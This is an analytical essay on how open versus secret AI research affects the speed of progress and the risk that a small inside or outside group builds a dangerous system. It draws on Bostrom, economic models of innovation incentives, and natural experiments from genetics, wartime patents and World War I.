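# Open versus secret AI research: effects on the speed of progress and on the chance that a small group builds a dangerous system

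## What can be open and what can be secret in AI research

Organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can be open about their methods, computer code and finished systems by making them available to outsiders, or they can keep some or all of these secret. A decade ago the leading laboratories published much of what they found. As of the end of 2026, several of them keep the methods behind their best systems secret, while others, many of them Chinese, let anyone download their finished systems.

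A familiar argument holds that publishing research speeds up the whole field, because others can build on a result without rediscovering it. It also holds that secrecy forces each laboratory to find everything out for itself, which slows progress and concentrates the work in the few organisations rich enough to continue alone. People who want rapid progress take this as a case for openness. Those who fear advanced AI have used it to support both openness and secrecy, depending on whether they worry more about concentrated power or about speed.

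The argument over openness treats how fast the field moves and who ends up with the most capable system as one question, but they are separate. Three rich companies could make very fast progress in secret, and a slow field could still put powerful tools in many people's hands. Evidence that publication speeds up research would therefore not show who benefits from it.

### How a model comes to exist

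An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows step by step. In ordinary software, programmers write out the whole procedure, while in modern AI they write an algorithm that learns. The model begins as a very large set of random numbers. It makes a prediction, such as the next word in a sentence, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over an enormous collection of text or images is called training, and the resulting numbers are the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

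Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model. A chip performing a million billion operations per second would need about nineteen years to do that many. Copying the finished weights, by contrast, takes almost no compute.

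The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time. It includes models that developers have built but not released, so the models the public can see may be less capable.

### The parts of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "openness" by default to mean the prompt release of source code and free publication about algorithms and ideas. But he also describes it as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree, including openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He notes that even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its meetings. His list omits model weights, which should be considered separately because they are expensive to produce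 and the easiest part to copy.

| Part of the work | What outsiders receive | What it can let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Descriptions of algorithms and training recipes | Build something similar |
| Source code | The programs that train or run the model | Repeat the work with less guessing |
| Data | The training material, or a full account of it | Check what the model learned from, or retrain it |
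| Weights | The finished numbers | Run and modify the model without permission |
| Safety techniques | Methods for testing and controlling models | Apply them to their own models |
| Capabilities | Test results and demonstrations | Judge how advanced the system is |
| Goals and plans | Intended uses, forecasts, arrangements for oversight | Object, supervise or prepare |

Method openness means publishing the science and code so that others can build the same system. Capability disclosure means telling outsiders what a system can do without telling them how to build it. In *Clopen AI*, the computer scientist Victoria Krakovna (2016) similarly distinguished technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on an ethics board). She would also split the source code, publishing the part that specifies the system's goals and withholding the part that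 makes it good at achieving them. It is harder to see how this would work for today's language models, because their goals depend heavily on training data and human ratings and are not written in a few readable lines of code.

The right-hand column of the table shows only possibilities. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, separate the properties of a release from the actions it makes possible and from the effects people hope for. Their example is a model whose licence allows anyone to modify it, but whose fine-tuning takes so much compute that most of the people it was meant for can't.

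Withholding the details of a system also differs from hiding that the system exists. If a company announces a model but says nothing about how it was built, competitors learn that such a model is possible and officials know whom to question. If the company hides the whole project, outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about. Just knowing that an important technology has become possible is valuable, and Bostrom notes that an inventor can profit simply from being the first to know. A company that deploys a model internally, before or without releasing it, may disclose that the model exists or hide it entirely.

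### Three awkward cases

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 with its weights and an account of its training methods, but without the training data. The Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source requires more than this, though many people would call R1 open source. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Initiative's definition for AI requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but not the data itself. Developers usually give less information than that. The software organisation Mozilla examined 16 notable releases for its September 2026 report and found none with the complete data recipe, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty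 and infrastructure* (2026). Some developers release more. A Swiss public consortium, for example, published weights, data and training code together.

The accurate term for R1 and most models like it is therefore "open-weight model", which means a model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the rest is released. Anyone with a copy can run it and fine-tune it. Without the training data, however, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check whether its test questions were in that data. Wan and colleagues found that no company they assessed, open or closed, adequately disclosed this overlap.

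A published paper can also reveal less than it seems to. Krakovna observed that researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from the paper alone, because it depends on hyperparameters (settings that the original team tuned by trial and error) and on differences between computing systems. She took this as a reason to think papers less dangerous than code, but it also makes them less useful to honest competitors. A method should count as open only if a competent team with enough compute could build the same thing from what is public, so a vague paper does not make its method open, however widely it is read. Disclosures about capabilities can be just as vague. Wan and colleagues tightened their scoring partly because earlier editions had given credit for descriptions as broad as "text generation".

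The third case dates from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing new results from what it calls an internal frontier model. The release held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published summaries of its reasoning for ten of the families. OpenAI also disclosed the average amount of computation used, equivalent to about three hours in ChatGPT Pro. It withheld the prompts and the compute used on each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and it has neither released nor named the model.

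OpenAI made the proofs public but not the method that produced them. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others, and that about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. OpenAI's account of how the model found the proofs is harder to check. The company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

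Press accounts disagree about how far outside mathematicians have backed the results. Engadget wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them, which fits better with Engadget's remark that mathematicians still need to assess the results. The release is best described as a large disclosure of capability that reveals very little about methods.

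### From publishing to withholding

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with code. He judged most leading developers to be very open, though not completely so. OpenAI went further at its founding in 2015, promising to encourage its researchers to publish their code and to share any patents with the world (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

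In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in an email to colleagues that it would make sense for the organisation to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He worried that someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could use published work to build an unsafe AI. For the time being he favoured sharing everything, to help with recruitment. OpenAI made the email public in March 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduces the passage.

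OpenAI generally disclosed less with each model from GPT-1 to GPT-4. It published the code and weights of GPT-1, its first large language model. It released a smaller version of GPT-2 before the full one, citing the danger of influence campaigns. It did not release GPT-3's weights, but its paper described the model's architecture, size and mixture of training data. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, omitted those details as well as the hardware, compute and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as its reasons.

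It is hard to tell which reason led OpenAI to close its research. Björkegren notes that some observers pointed to the timing, since companies turned to secrecy just as their models became worth money. The email shows that OpenAI had a safety argument for closing before it had a product to protect, but not that this argument was decisive seven years later.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, moved in the opposite direction for a while. In February 2023 it announced Llama, a language model, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and were approved. A week later someone leaked them to the public. Meta first tried to have the copies removed, but in July it released the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China followed with open-weight models of their own. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had long published prolifically but became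 more guarded. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to a regular measure of how open AI companies are. Academics score the companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, the highest result in any year. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each, according to the summary in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

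The fall of 17 points overstates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues rewrote the test between the two editions, so 55 of the 100 indicators are new, only 9 are unchanged, and several others are stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution for this reason. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies willing to submit a report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%.

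The scores also show that the different parts of openness are only loosely related. The five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged about 50 points and the eight others about 35, on a rough calculation from Wan and colleagues' group averages. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that advantage, since the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Anthropic, which offered Claude only as a service, outscored Meta, which let anyone download Llama 4.

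### Who publishes weights at the end of 2026

The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Tech.eu lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among the leaders in Mozilla's assessment, with the best of them still somewhat behind the best closed models. DeepSeek built its reputation on open weights. The phone maker Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models openly in September 2026, TechNode reported. In November, Baidu published the weights of a new low-cost model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

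Mistral has alternated between withholding its models' weights and publishing them. It offered Mistral Medium 3 only as a service in 2025, then published the weights of Medium 3.5 under a licence that restricts commercial use by companies above a certain revenue. Meta now does both. It released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. In November it released Muse Ember, for which it charges by the amount of text processed. PYMNTS mentions published weights for Baidu's model but not for Meta's.

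OpenAI and Google release the weights of some less capable models, the gpt-oss and Gemma families, and sell access to their flagships. Anthropic sells access to Claude. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it has approved. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Restricting access this way is a form of structured access, in which outsiders may use or study a model under certain conditions but never receive its weights.

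### The two small groups

A dangerous system here means one that could cause large-scale harm, through misuse or by escaping its developers' control. The fear that a small group will build one is about two different sets of people.

An outside small group is a few people who lack a large developer's resources and build on what others have released. They might fine-tune a downloaded model or build a new system using published methods. What they can build depends on how much is public and how much compute they can get.

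A small inside group is the few people in a company or government who control or know about an advanced system. They already have the compute and the weights, and secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing what the group can do with them. The people at OpenAI who could use the mathematical model before the company mentioned it in September 2026 were such a group, whether or not the model was dangerous.

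Bostrom expects openness to make it less likely that one developer gets far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But his paper also describes a situation in which enough hardware already exists and only a final idea is missing. If the other ideas are public, the group that supplies the last one could be very small, even a "guy in a garage". Greater openness therefore reveals what leading developers are doing but also helps outsiders, so a policy that guards against either group may strengthen the other.

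Many actors belong to neither group. The bad actor in Sutskever's email has overwhelming hardware, which makes him a rival developer or a state, and a large company that downloads an open-weight model is not a small group either. Thieves who steal secret weights are harder to classify, because they have the resources of outsiders but hold weights meant only for insiders. They get the weights through weak security rather than openness, since the developer chose to publish nothing.

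## The argument that publication speeds up progress

The claim that publishing AI research speeds up the field rests on four premises:

1. Many people can use an idea at once without using it up.
2. New work combines earlier work, so researchers who know more of what others have found can do more.
3. Researchers who know what others have found don't spend time finding it again.
4. Enough people go on doing research when they cannot keep the results to themselves.

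Many people can use the same idea at once. An algorithm can run in two data centres at the same time, whereas a chip can only be in one. In his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes that "a good idea shared costs nothing, yet multiplies". This is a slight overstatement, because reading, understanding and implementing someone else's idea takes time, though usually much less than coming up with it.

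### Five laboratories and a hundred ideas

Some arithmetic shows how much duplication could matter. Suppose there are 100 ideas worth finding, and each of five laboratories finds 10 of them at random in a year. If they all keep their results secret, each ends the year knowing only its own 10.

Suppose the five laboratories pool their results at the end of the year. The chance that one laboratory has missed a given idea is 0.9, and the chance that all five have missed it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The pool therefore holds about 100 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 41 distinct ideas, so each laboratory has about four times as many ideas as it would have under secrecy. The laboratories made 50 finds in total, so about 9 were duplicates. If they had announced each find immediately, the others could have avoided these duplicates by looking elsewhere.

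In the first year, the laboratories find 41 different ideas between them whether or not they keep their work secret. Secrecy slows discovery later, because secret laboratories keep rediscovering ideas that others have already found. After two years, laboratories that pool their ideas annually each hold about 77. Secret laboratories hold 20 each and about 67 between them, and a third of their finds have been duplicates.

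The difference is larger when ideas must be combined. Bostrom sketches a model in which building an AI takes several key ideas and researchers find each one independently, though he calls it too simple to be realistic. Suppose it takes three ideas, and a laboratory has a 10% chance of finding any one of them in a year. Its chance of finding all three is 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of five secret laboratories does so is about 0.5%. If the five pool their results, the chance rises to about 7%. Bostrom uses the model to explain why large organisations would have an advantage in a completely secret field, since they can pool ideas internally.

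The five-laboratory example assumes that all ideas are equally valuable and equally hard to find, that the laboratories search independently, and that each can use an idea as soon as it hears about it. In practice, researchers often trained in the same places and try the same things. If all five laboratories found the same 10 ideas, pooling them at the end of the year would add nothing, though continuous sharing would still help. If each laboratory kept to its own speciality, the pool would hold 50 different ideas.

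Sharing may also change which ideas people explore. Bostrom mentions the worry that contributors to open-source projects build on what is already there and so miss better designs. Duplicated work has some value, since a second team that gets the same result gives everyone more reason to believe it. Real laboratories are also less isolated than the secret ones in the example, because staff change jobs and take ideas with them.

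The example also assumes that each laboratory still finds 10 ideas a year once it can no longer keep them to itself, which is the assumption economists have criticized most.

### Why companies might do less research

A company may not pay for research if its competitors can copy the results immediately. If it spends heavily on a better training method and others can use it the next day, competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the model, and the company never earns back what it spent. Bostrom traces this objection to the economists Joseph Schumpeter (1942) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). On this view, secrets and patents make existing ideas more expensive to use, but they also protect the profits that fund new ones.

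If openness led each of the five laboratories to do half as much research, each would find 5 ideas and the pool would hold about 23. Each laboratory would still know more than twice as many ideas as the 10 it would know under secrecy, and they would have to cut their research by almost 80% before that advantage disappeared. But with research halved, the five together would have found only 23 ideas, compared with 41 under secrecy. So openness could slow discovery across the field even while every laboratory knew more.

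Growth theorists who built on Arrow's work argued that lasting technological progress cannot be properly modelled under perfect competition. Boldrin and Levine, in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, point out that later models produce persistent growth without increasing returns. Bostrom cites their work for the point that some incentives to innovate would remain in an open field, and he lists several.

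Companies still have reasons to do research when they publish the results. Doing their own research is partly how they gain absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use other people's research, so a company that stopped would find it harder to benefit from what others publish. The first company to have an idea also gets a temporary monopoly, even if it tells everyone, because copying takes time and effort.

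A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads, which economists call a complementary asset. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to extract ore that was previously out of reach. It profits from its own deposits even if every other mining company copies the technique, though less than if they had to pay for it. An AI company's complementary assets are its compute and its existing customers. The owner of the largest data centres gains from a more efficient algorithm even when everyone has it, because it can run it on more chips than anyone else.

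The last incentive is reputation. Researchers like to publish because it shows other employers what they can do, and Bostrom thinks the most talented young researchers gain the most from this. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore benefits from letting them publish, although it could still patent the results.

I expect complementary assets to be the most durable of these incentives in AI, since a competitor can copy an algorithm much faster than it can build a data centre. Recruitment looks weaker, since it was Sutskever's reason for sharing everything in 2016 and OpenAI still closed its research later. Bostrom accepts that investment could fall if all the incentives from monopoly disappeared. He weighs this against the duplicated work that openness avoids and the cost of negotiating "patent thickets", the overlapping claims that an innovator must get past to bring a product to market.

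### When free inventions displace paid ones

Free inventions can also reduce others' incentive to invent. *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) models an economy in which companies invent products for profit and philanthropists give away the designs of the products they invent. Products made from the free designs sell at the cost of making them, while companies add a markup to theirs. Consumers therefore move some of their spending to the products without a markup, so companies earn less from each invention and employ fewer people to invent.

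The model makes other assumptions that favor the philanthropists. Their work costs the economy nothing, and every new product, free or paid, makes the next one cheaper to invent. Free research always raises growth at first, but it lowers long-run growth if markups are below about 70%, because the economy then loses more paid inventions than it gains free ones. In one of Saint-Paul's numerical examples, companies charge a markup of about 43% and the economy would grow by 1% a year without philanthropy. Each extra unit of free research then lowers long-run growth by 0.38 percentage points. (By his formula, a unit is a number of free inventors equal to 1% of the paid workforce.) He adds that the damage would be greater if philanthropists drew talent away from companies, made products that suited customers less well, or produced free versions of things already on sale.

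It is unclear whether AI falls above or below the 70% line. An extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, so markups can be very high, but every use of an AI model takes some compute. More importantly, Saint-Paul's free inventions are finished products that compete with paid ones. An open-weight model fits that description fairly well, but a published training method fits it less well because a company can use the method to improve the product it sells.

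The result can reverse when each invention builds on the last. In *Information sharing and cumulative innovation in business networks* (Saint-Paul, 2003), competing firms each make successive advances at some average rate. If *N* firms share every discovery, each advances *N* times as fast as it would if all of them kept their discoveries secret. For example, five firms that would each have advanced once every five years would all advance once a year.

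A firm that shares an advance gives up its advantage over its competitors, but those competitors then all work on the next advance. For some values of the model's parameters, this benefit outweighs the lost advantage. Sharing is then in a firm's interest even if nobody punishes firms that keep their results secret, because secrecy means waiting longer for the next advance. But there is always another equilibrium in which nobody shares, since a firm that expects nothing in return has no reason to share.

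This argument holds only if everyone's profits rise when the whole industry advances and there is always another advance to make. A developer who expects one final advance to settle the contest has no reason to share it. Its competitors can foresee this, which weakens their reason to share the advance before it. The model therefore fits AI developers who expect to keep improving and selling their products better than it fits those who expect a decisive final advance.

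### One laboratory opening up, or all of them

Bostrom distinguishes a single laboratory's decision to be more open from a general rule, such as a law or a strong professional norm, that pushes every developer towards openness. The two create different incentives.

A general rule of openness lowers what every developer can earn from its own discoveries, but it also reduces duplication and lets information flow between organisations. Bostrom says that which effect is larger depends on the context and the kind of openness. He adds that a rule that slowed research slightly could still leave people better off, because they would get cheaper access to what already exists. If it slowed research a great deal, the losses would probably outweigh that gain, especially over long periods.

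When one laboratory chooses to share its research, its competitors can use its ideas for free and still profit from their own secrets. Bostrom therefore thinks it plausible that one laboratory's decision to open up speeds up progress, especially if it publishes theory or better processes rather than a product that competes with commercial ones. His main reason for doubt is Saint-Paul's argument about philanthropists.

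His case also assumes that the money the laboratory gives up would otherwise have been spent on consumption with no effect on technology. This is reasonable for a philanthropist but much less so for a company that funds its next training run from revenue. If Anthropic published the methods behind Claude and lost customers as a result, the field would gain the methods but lose some of the research those customers were funding.

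*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a company's decision about whether to release its AI models. It finds that release becomes less attractive as the company's quality lead over open alternatives grows, and that a company far enough ahead may even want to make the open-source community less efficient. If so, the companies with the most to reveal are the least likely to reveal it voluntarily, which fits the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones.

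A general rule could reach the leaders, but its effect would depend on what it made them publish. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies how regulation changes incentives by representing a developer's openness as a single number between 0 and 1, and acknowledges that this is an abstraction. Companies would lose little of their competitive advantage if they had to publish safety test results and much more if they had to publish model weights, so the same number could stand for very different losses.

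### Three different speeds

"Progress" can mean how fast the leading developer advances, how fast its followers advance, or how fast people put AI to use. Openness affects each differently.

Suppose one of the five laboratories is much stronger than the rest and finds 30 ideas a year, while the other four find 5 each. If they all share their results, each has about 43 different ideas. Each follower then has more than eight times as many ideas as before, while the leader has less than 50% more. The example overstates the leader's gain because it assumes that laboratories find ideas at random. If followers mostly rediscover what the leader found a year earlier, the leader learns almost nothing new from their publications.

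The leader's pace may also depend more on compute than on ideas. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Over the period, improvements shared across the field raised performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have, while the compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold.

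Methods mattered more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50, and shared and proprietary techniques contributed about equally. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. This pattern fits the idea that openness mainly helps followers, who can use better methods to make up for having fewer chips.

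But I don't think the study shows that publication does little for the leader. Its measure of shared progress covers every improvement common to the field, including those that spread when staff changed laboratories or that several laboratories found independently. The study also starts after some of the most important publications. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Without it, developers might not have found it worthwhile to spend so much on compute, and the study counts the resulting gains as gains from compute.

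Bostrom finds the case for openness most straightforward when it comes to putting AI to use. Free code and published algorithms let more people use existing techniques at little extra cost, although he expected a small effect because so much was already public. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), downloadable weights and an inspectable design make it cheaper for a business to adapt a model to its own needs. The cost of adapting a model is separate from the fee for using it, so a closed model with a low fee can also spread quickly.

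Björkegren found that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after open and closed model releases, which is some indirect evidence that investors see the two differently. One explanation he offers is that established technology companies can fund their own AI investments, whereas open models let a wider range of firms invest. He also lists other explanations, including that investors expect open advances to bring faster growth or greater existential risk, and the bond data don't show which is correct.

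People can't use an open model if they lack the data, computing infrastructure or expertise to run it, as Marwala's foreword warns. A hospital without engineers may benefit more from a paid service than from free model weights.

If a leading company published everything it knew, competitors could catch up by a year and thousands of businesses could adapt its models, but the world's most capable system might still arrive at almost the same date. The leader would build that system sooner only if outsiders contributed something it lacked. *Open Sourcing GPTs* suggests that companies hope for this, since AI has more uses than any one firm can explore and outside developers can improve a company's models faster than the company could alone.

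### How much faster overall

Bostrom judges that marginal increases in openness would have at most a modest influence on the speed of AI development. But most AI research was already open when he wrote. Returning to the publishing habits of 2017 would now be a much larger change than the one he considered, so his judgement doesn't show that today's secrecy slows progress only modestly.

Publication would speed up progress more if outsiders worked on different problems from the leading laboratory, and if laboratories published enough detail for others to reproduce their results and kept up their research spending. It would also matter more if compute became harder to add. Mertens and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing at its past rate, and expect frontier progress to depend more on better methods if it doesn't. Each laboratory would then lose more by not knowing what the others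 had found.

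## What the evidence says about openness and speed

To test whether access to other people's work speeds up research, economists have looked for cases in which some research became easier or harder to use for reasons that had little to do with how promising it was. The best cases come from genetics, wartime patents and the collapse of international science after 1914. None involves AI, and we can't observe how AI would have progressed over the past ten years if every laboratory had kept its methods secret. Comparing open fields with secretive ones doesn't settle much, because researchers may publish more in fields that are already moving fast.

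### Mice and genes

In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, signed agreements that loosened property restrictions on academics who used certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research using those mice with later research using engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover, a method economists call difference-in-differences. As an invented example, if research using the covered mice grew by 30% and research using the others grew by 10%, the method would attribute 20 percentage points of the growth to the agreements and the other 10 to trends across the field.

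Research using the covered mice increased significantly, and Murray and colleagues attribute the increase to scientists exploring a wider range of questions. New researchers also entered the area. Scientists did not create fewer new mice, although weaker property rights could have removed the incentive to make them. But these scientists were academics, who depend on grants and reputation and lose less than a company would when others use their work.

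The agreements gave scientists easier terms for using the mice, which scientific papers had already described. The closest parallel in AI is probably a developer releasing a model's weights under a permissive licence, rather than publishing a new training method.

The sequencing of the human genome offers a similar comparison. Celera, a private company, and the public Human Genome Project took different approaches, so each sequenced some genes before the other. Celera held the genes it sequenced first as intellectual property for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and they entered the public domain. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's rights reduced later scientific research and product development on those genes by about 20–30%, and that the reduction persisted after the genes became free for anyone to use.

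Genetics as a whole may have lost less than 20–30% of its research, because a scientist who avoided a Celera gene may have studied another gene instead. The comparison then counts that choice twice, as a loss for the first gene and a gain for the second. The same problem affects the mouse study. Williams also compares what happened with what would have happened if Celera's genes had always been public. If Celera's expectation of owning genes led it to read some sooner than the public project would have, that earlier start offsets part of the loss.

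### Inventions under wartime secrecy

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep roughly 11,200 patent applications secret, mostly in fields that mattered to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Each order halted examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. When the war ended, the office lifted nearly all the orders at once (Gross 2019, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*).

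Because the secrecy orders ended together, an invention from 1940 stayed secret for about five years and one from 1945 for only months. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports, using Gross's data, that later inventors cited secret patents 15% more often if they were filed in 1945 than if they were filed in 1940. Citations are a rough measure of how much later invention builds on a patent. The difference can't all be attributed to secrecy, though, because wartime technology changed quickly and the 1945 inventions may have been more useful for other reasons.

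Gross also found that secrecy reduced and delayed follow-on invention, and that fewer new inventors began to patent. In the later version of the study, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), he adds that companies under secrecy orders shifted their patenting into other fields until at least 1960. The orders do appear to have achieved their purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

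A secrecy order withheld a company's patent as well as barring publication, so the company also lost its reward for the invention. An AI company that chooses to keep a method secret can still profit from it. Gross's results therefore probably exaggerate how much voluntary secrecy discourages the company that practises it, but they are a better guide to how much secrecy harms everyone else.

### Scientists cut off from foreign work

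Scientists who cite the best recent research also tend to write more influential papers. In VoxEU, the economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger explain that this correlation proves little because the most productive scientists may simply cite each other, as the founders of quantum physics did. To test whether access to research itself matters, they studied the First World War and the subsequent boycott of German and Austrian scientists, when scientists suddenly lost that access.

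*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, first checks that World War I reduced the exchange of ideas between countries. After 1914, citations to recent foreign research fell, and the titles of papers from different countries became less similar. The paper then compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. The war disrupted the lives of both groups, but the first group also lost access to much of the research it built on.

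After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that won Nobel nominations. They also coined fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%, according to Schwarz and his co-authors. A few excellent papers seem to matter far more than many good ones. If the same holds in AI, the number of papers a laboratory publishes is a poor measure of how much it is holding back.

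The most prolific scientists suffered the largest absolute declines. This is consistent with the five-laboratory arithmetic, in which the strongest laboratory gained proportionally least from sharing, because a scientist who writes ten papers a year can lose more papers than one who writes two without losing a larger share. Still, the finding counts against the idea that people at the front of a field can do without everyone else. The scientists lost visits, letters and conferences as well as journals, so the study measures the effect of isolation more than that of losing access to publications alone.

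### Disclosing during the work or at the end

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes a randomized experiment on when people should disclose their work. The experiment was a two-week programming contest on a computational biology problem, with $18,000 in prizes and 733 participants in matched groups. Contestants in one group could study and reuse each other's submissions during the contest, while submissions in another group stayed private until the end. A computer scored each submission (Joho the Blog, *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation*, 2014), so contestants who could see the others' code also knew which code worked best.

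Disclosing submissions during the contest helped people improve on good solutions, but they tried fewer approaches. Scores rose smoothly and clustered near the best one, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials. When submissions stayed private, more people took part, worked harder and experimented more independently, although much of that effort went into worse approaches. The lower effort under open rules fits Arrow's worry about incentives.

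Innovation Growth Lab suggests early disclosure when people already know an approach that works and later disclosure when nobody does. Both rules in the experiment eventually made code public, so the results are more relevant to publication delays, like the six months for which Google DeepMind reportedly held back some papers, than to methods that a company never intends to publish.

Openness led to more varied research in the mouse study but to a narrower search in the contest. This is probably because geneticists used the same mouse to answer different questions, whereas every contestant was trying to raise the same score. AI research includes both kinds of work. A hospital and a linguist who download the same model will use it for different things. But leading developers compete on many of the same tests, and publishing everything immediately might push them all towards the same method.

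### Where better methods in AI came from

AI offers no comparison as clean as these, but researchers can ask which ideas improved the models and whether anyone published them. They usually measure a better method by the compute it saves. A method that matches an older one's performance with a tenth of the compute is a tenfold gain. By an earlier estimate, methods for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of that gain by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed.

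Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Two changes mattered much more, because their benefit grows with the amount of compute. The first replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, with the transformer. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The second change corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the compute that developers used in 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold, with factors of 352 from the transformer and 3.7 from the correction.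 Because such gains multiply, they are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88% of the total.

The two largest known improvements in training efficiency both reached the rest of the field through papers that companies allowed their staff to publish. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind researchers published the correction to earlier scaling laws in 2022. This is the best available evidence that today's leading models depend on open research.

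Gundlach and colleagues' result is biased because they could test only methods they knew about, which excludes any that companies kept secret. Their total is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of about 6.5. Secret methods could account for some of that gap, as could better data or errors in either estimate. Their conclusions also extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute used in the experiments, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

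In a regression by Mertens and colleagues, shared methods contributed over twice as much as proprietary ones to progress at the frontier. They measure test scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The score rose by 2.5 between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models at either end of their data. They estimate that compute added 2.9, methods shared across the field added 0.7 and the developer's own advantage added 0.3. They subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute and OpenAI's usual efficiency would predict.

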